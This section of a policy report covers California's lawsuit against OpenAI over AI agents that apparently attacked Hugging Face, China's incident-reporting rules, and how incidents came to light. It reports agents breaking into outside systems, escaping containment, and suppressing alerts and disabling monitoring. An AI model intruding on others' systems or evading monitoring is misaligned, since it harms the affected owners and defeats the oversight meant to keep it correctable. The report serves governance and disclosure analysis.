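California learned more through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, than through SB 53. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. In early September 2026 he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises an article in Politico. On 30 September his office served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,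 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint relies on two general laws that long predate SB 53:

| Legal ground | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and this was misleading |
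| Public nuisance, which protects rights shared by a community | OpenAI's tests endangered anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet |

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks restitution and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. An order to change how it tests models could matter more to OpenAI than the money.

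OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying such behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

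The number of incidents casts doubt on how transparent that effort was. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of about a third of them, but a company could reasonably describe several related escapes in one public entry. Bonta nevertheless called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

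The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the material OpenAI supplied included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, the state obtained a number by subpoena but few details about the events behind it. It could learn more through the lawsuit, since each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

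OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out is partly justified. Bonta cited the company's own October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He would have had less to cite against a rival that found the same problem and published nothing. Kolt and colleagues proposed legal protection for reports made in good faith because disclosure can put companies at this disadvantage.

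Other states have also asked for answers. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were making this demand. It said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company says the model was unreleased and for internal use only. The state prosecutors seem to have made this error when they had to rely on public information.

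### What China's incident rules would require

No comparable attack by a Chinese developer's agents has become public, so how China would handle one has to be inferred from its laws. The most relevant rules are the CAC's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to organisations that run networks in China or provide services through them. They cover many kinds of incident, from attacks to faulty software, but have no special category for AI.

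The Measures rank incidents at four levels and require reports on the top three. An incident can reach the lowest reportable level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An ordinary company must report to its provincial internet office within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. The organisation must submit a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident, covering the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what it has learned.

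Suppose agents from a laboratory in Beijing broke into a model-sharing platform in Hangzhou and caused losses of 8 million yuan. The platform would have to report within four hours, compared with five days for a serious breach under the EU's Code of Practice. The duty depends on the damage to the network, so it would apply whether the agents ran on a released model or a prototype. Such a rule avoids the EU's dispute about research.

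But the platform might not know who had attacked it, as was the case with Hugging Face, and officials would then need the laboratory to tell them. The laboratory would clearly have to report if its agents had also done enough damage to its own network, but it is less clear that it would have to if they had harmed only someone else's. If the agents read five datasets and caused little measurable loss, perhaps nobody would have to report.

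The information would go to the internet authorities and, if a crime was suspected, to the police. Both could act quickly and warn other networks. The Measures do not require them to tell the public, and do not require transcripts or test results that would help safety researchers understand why the agents attacked.

### What brought the facts out

OpenAI's report to the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident is the only incident report known to have been filed under a legal duty specific to AI. The report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained more than the company published. Most of what the public knows about the incidents came out in other ways.

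| Route | What it brought to light | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The attack on Hugging Face | The victim could not identify the attacker |
| Voluntary statement | OpenAI's responsibility, METR's findings, Anthropic's three intrusions | The company chose what to reveal and when |
| Outside researchers | The RubyGems case | They could see only the traces that agents left in public |
| State investigation | More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | It began only after a public scandal |

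Voluntary statements supplied the most detail. 第一财经 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during the summer that their models had entered outside systems. In September OpenAI described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. It published these after Hugging Face had made the first attack public and while regulators and journalists were asking questions. No one can know how much OpenAI would have revealed if its agents had attacked a company that had weaker defences and never noticed.

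Other developers had disclosed much less when the attack came to light. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported models escaping containment. It noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not prove they had had no such incidents. A regulator that judged safety by the number of published incidents would penalise the two companies that reported them.

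Each route also depended on the others. Hugging Face did not name the attacker in its notice, and the attacker remained unnamed until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's statement gave METR something to investigate, and the publicity gave California a reason to ask how many other cases there were. Without a first notice like Hugging Face's, an incident could remain unknown to every government involved. The most direct way to find such incidents would be to require developers to report unauthorised access to outside systems, whatever the model's status and whether or not anyone was hurt. This would work only if someone could check the developers' own records for unreported incidents.
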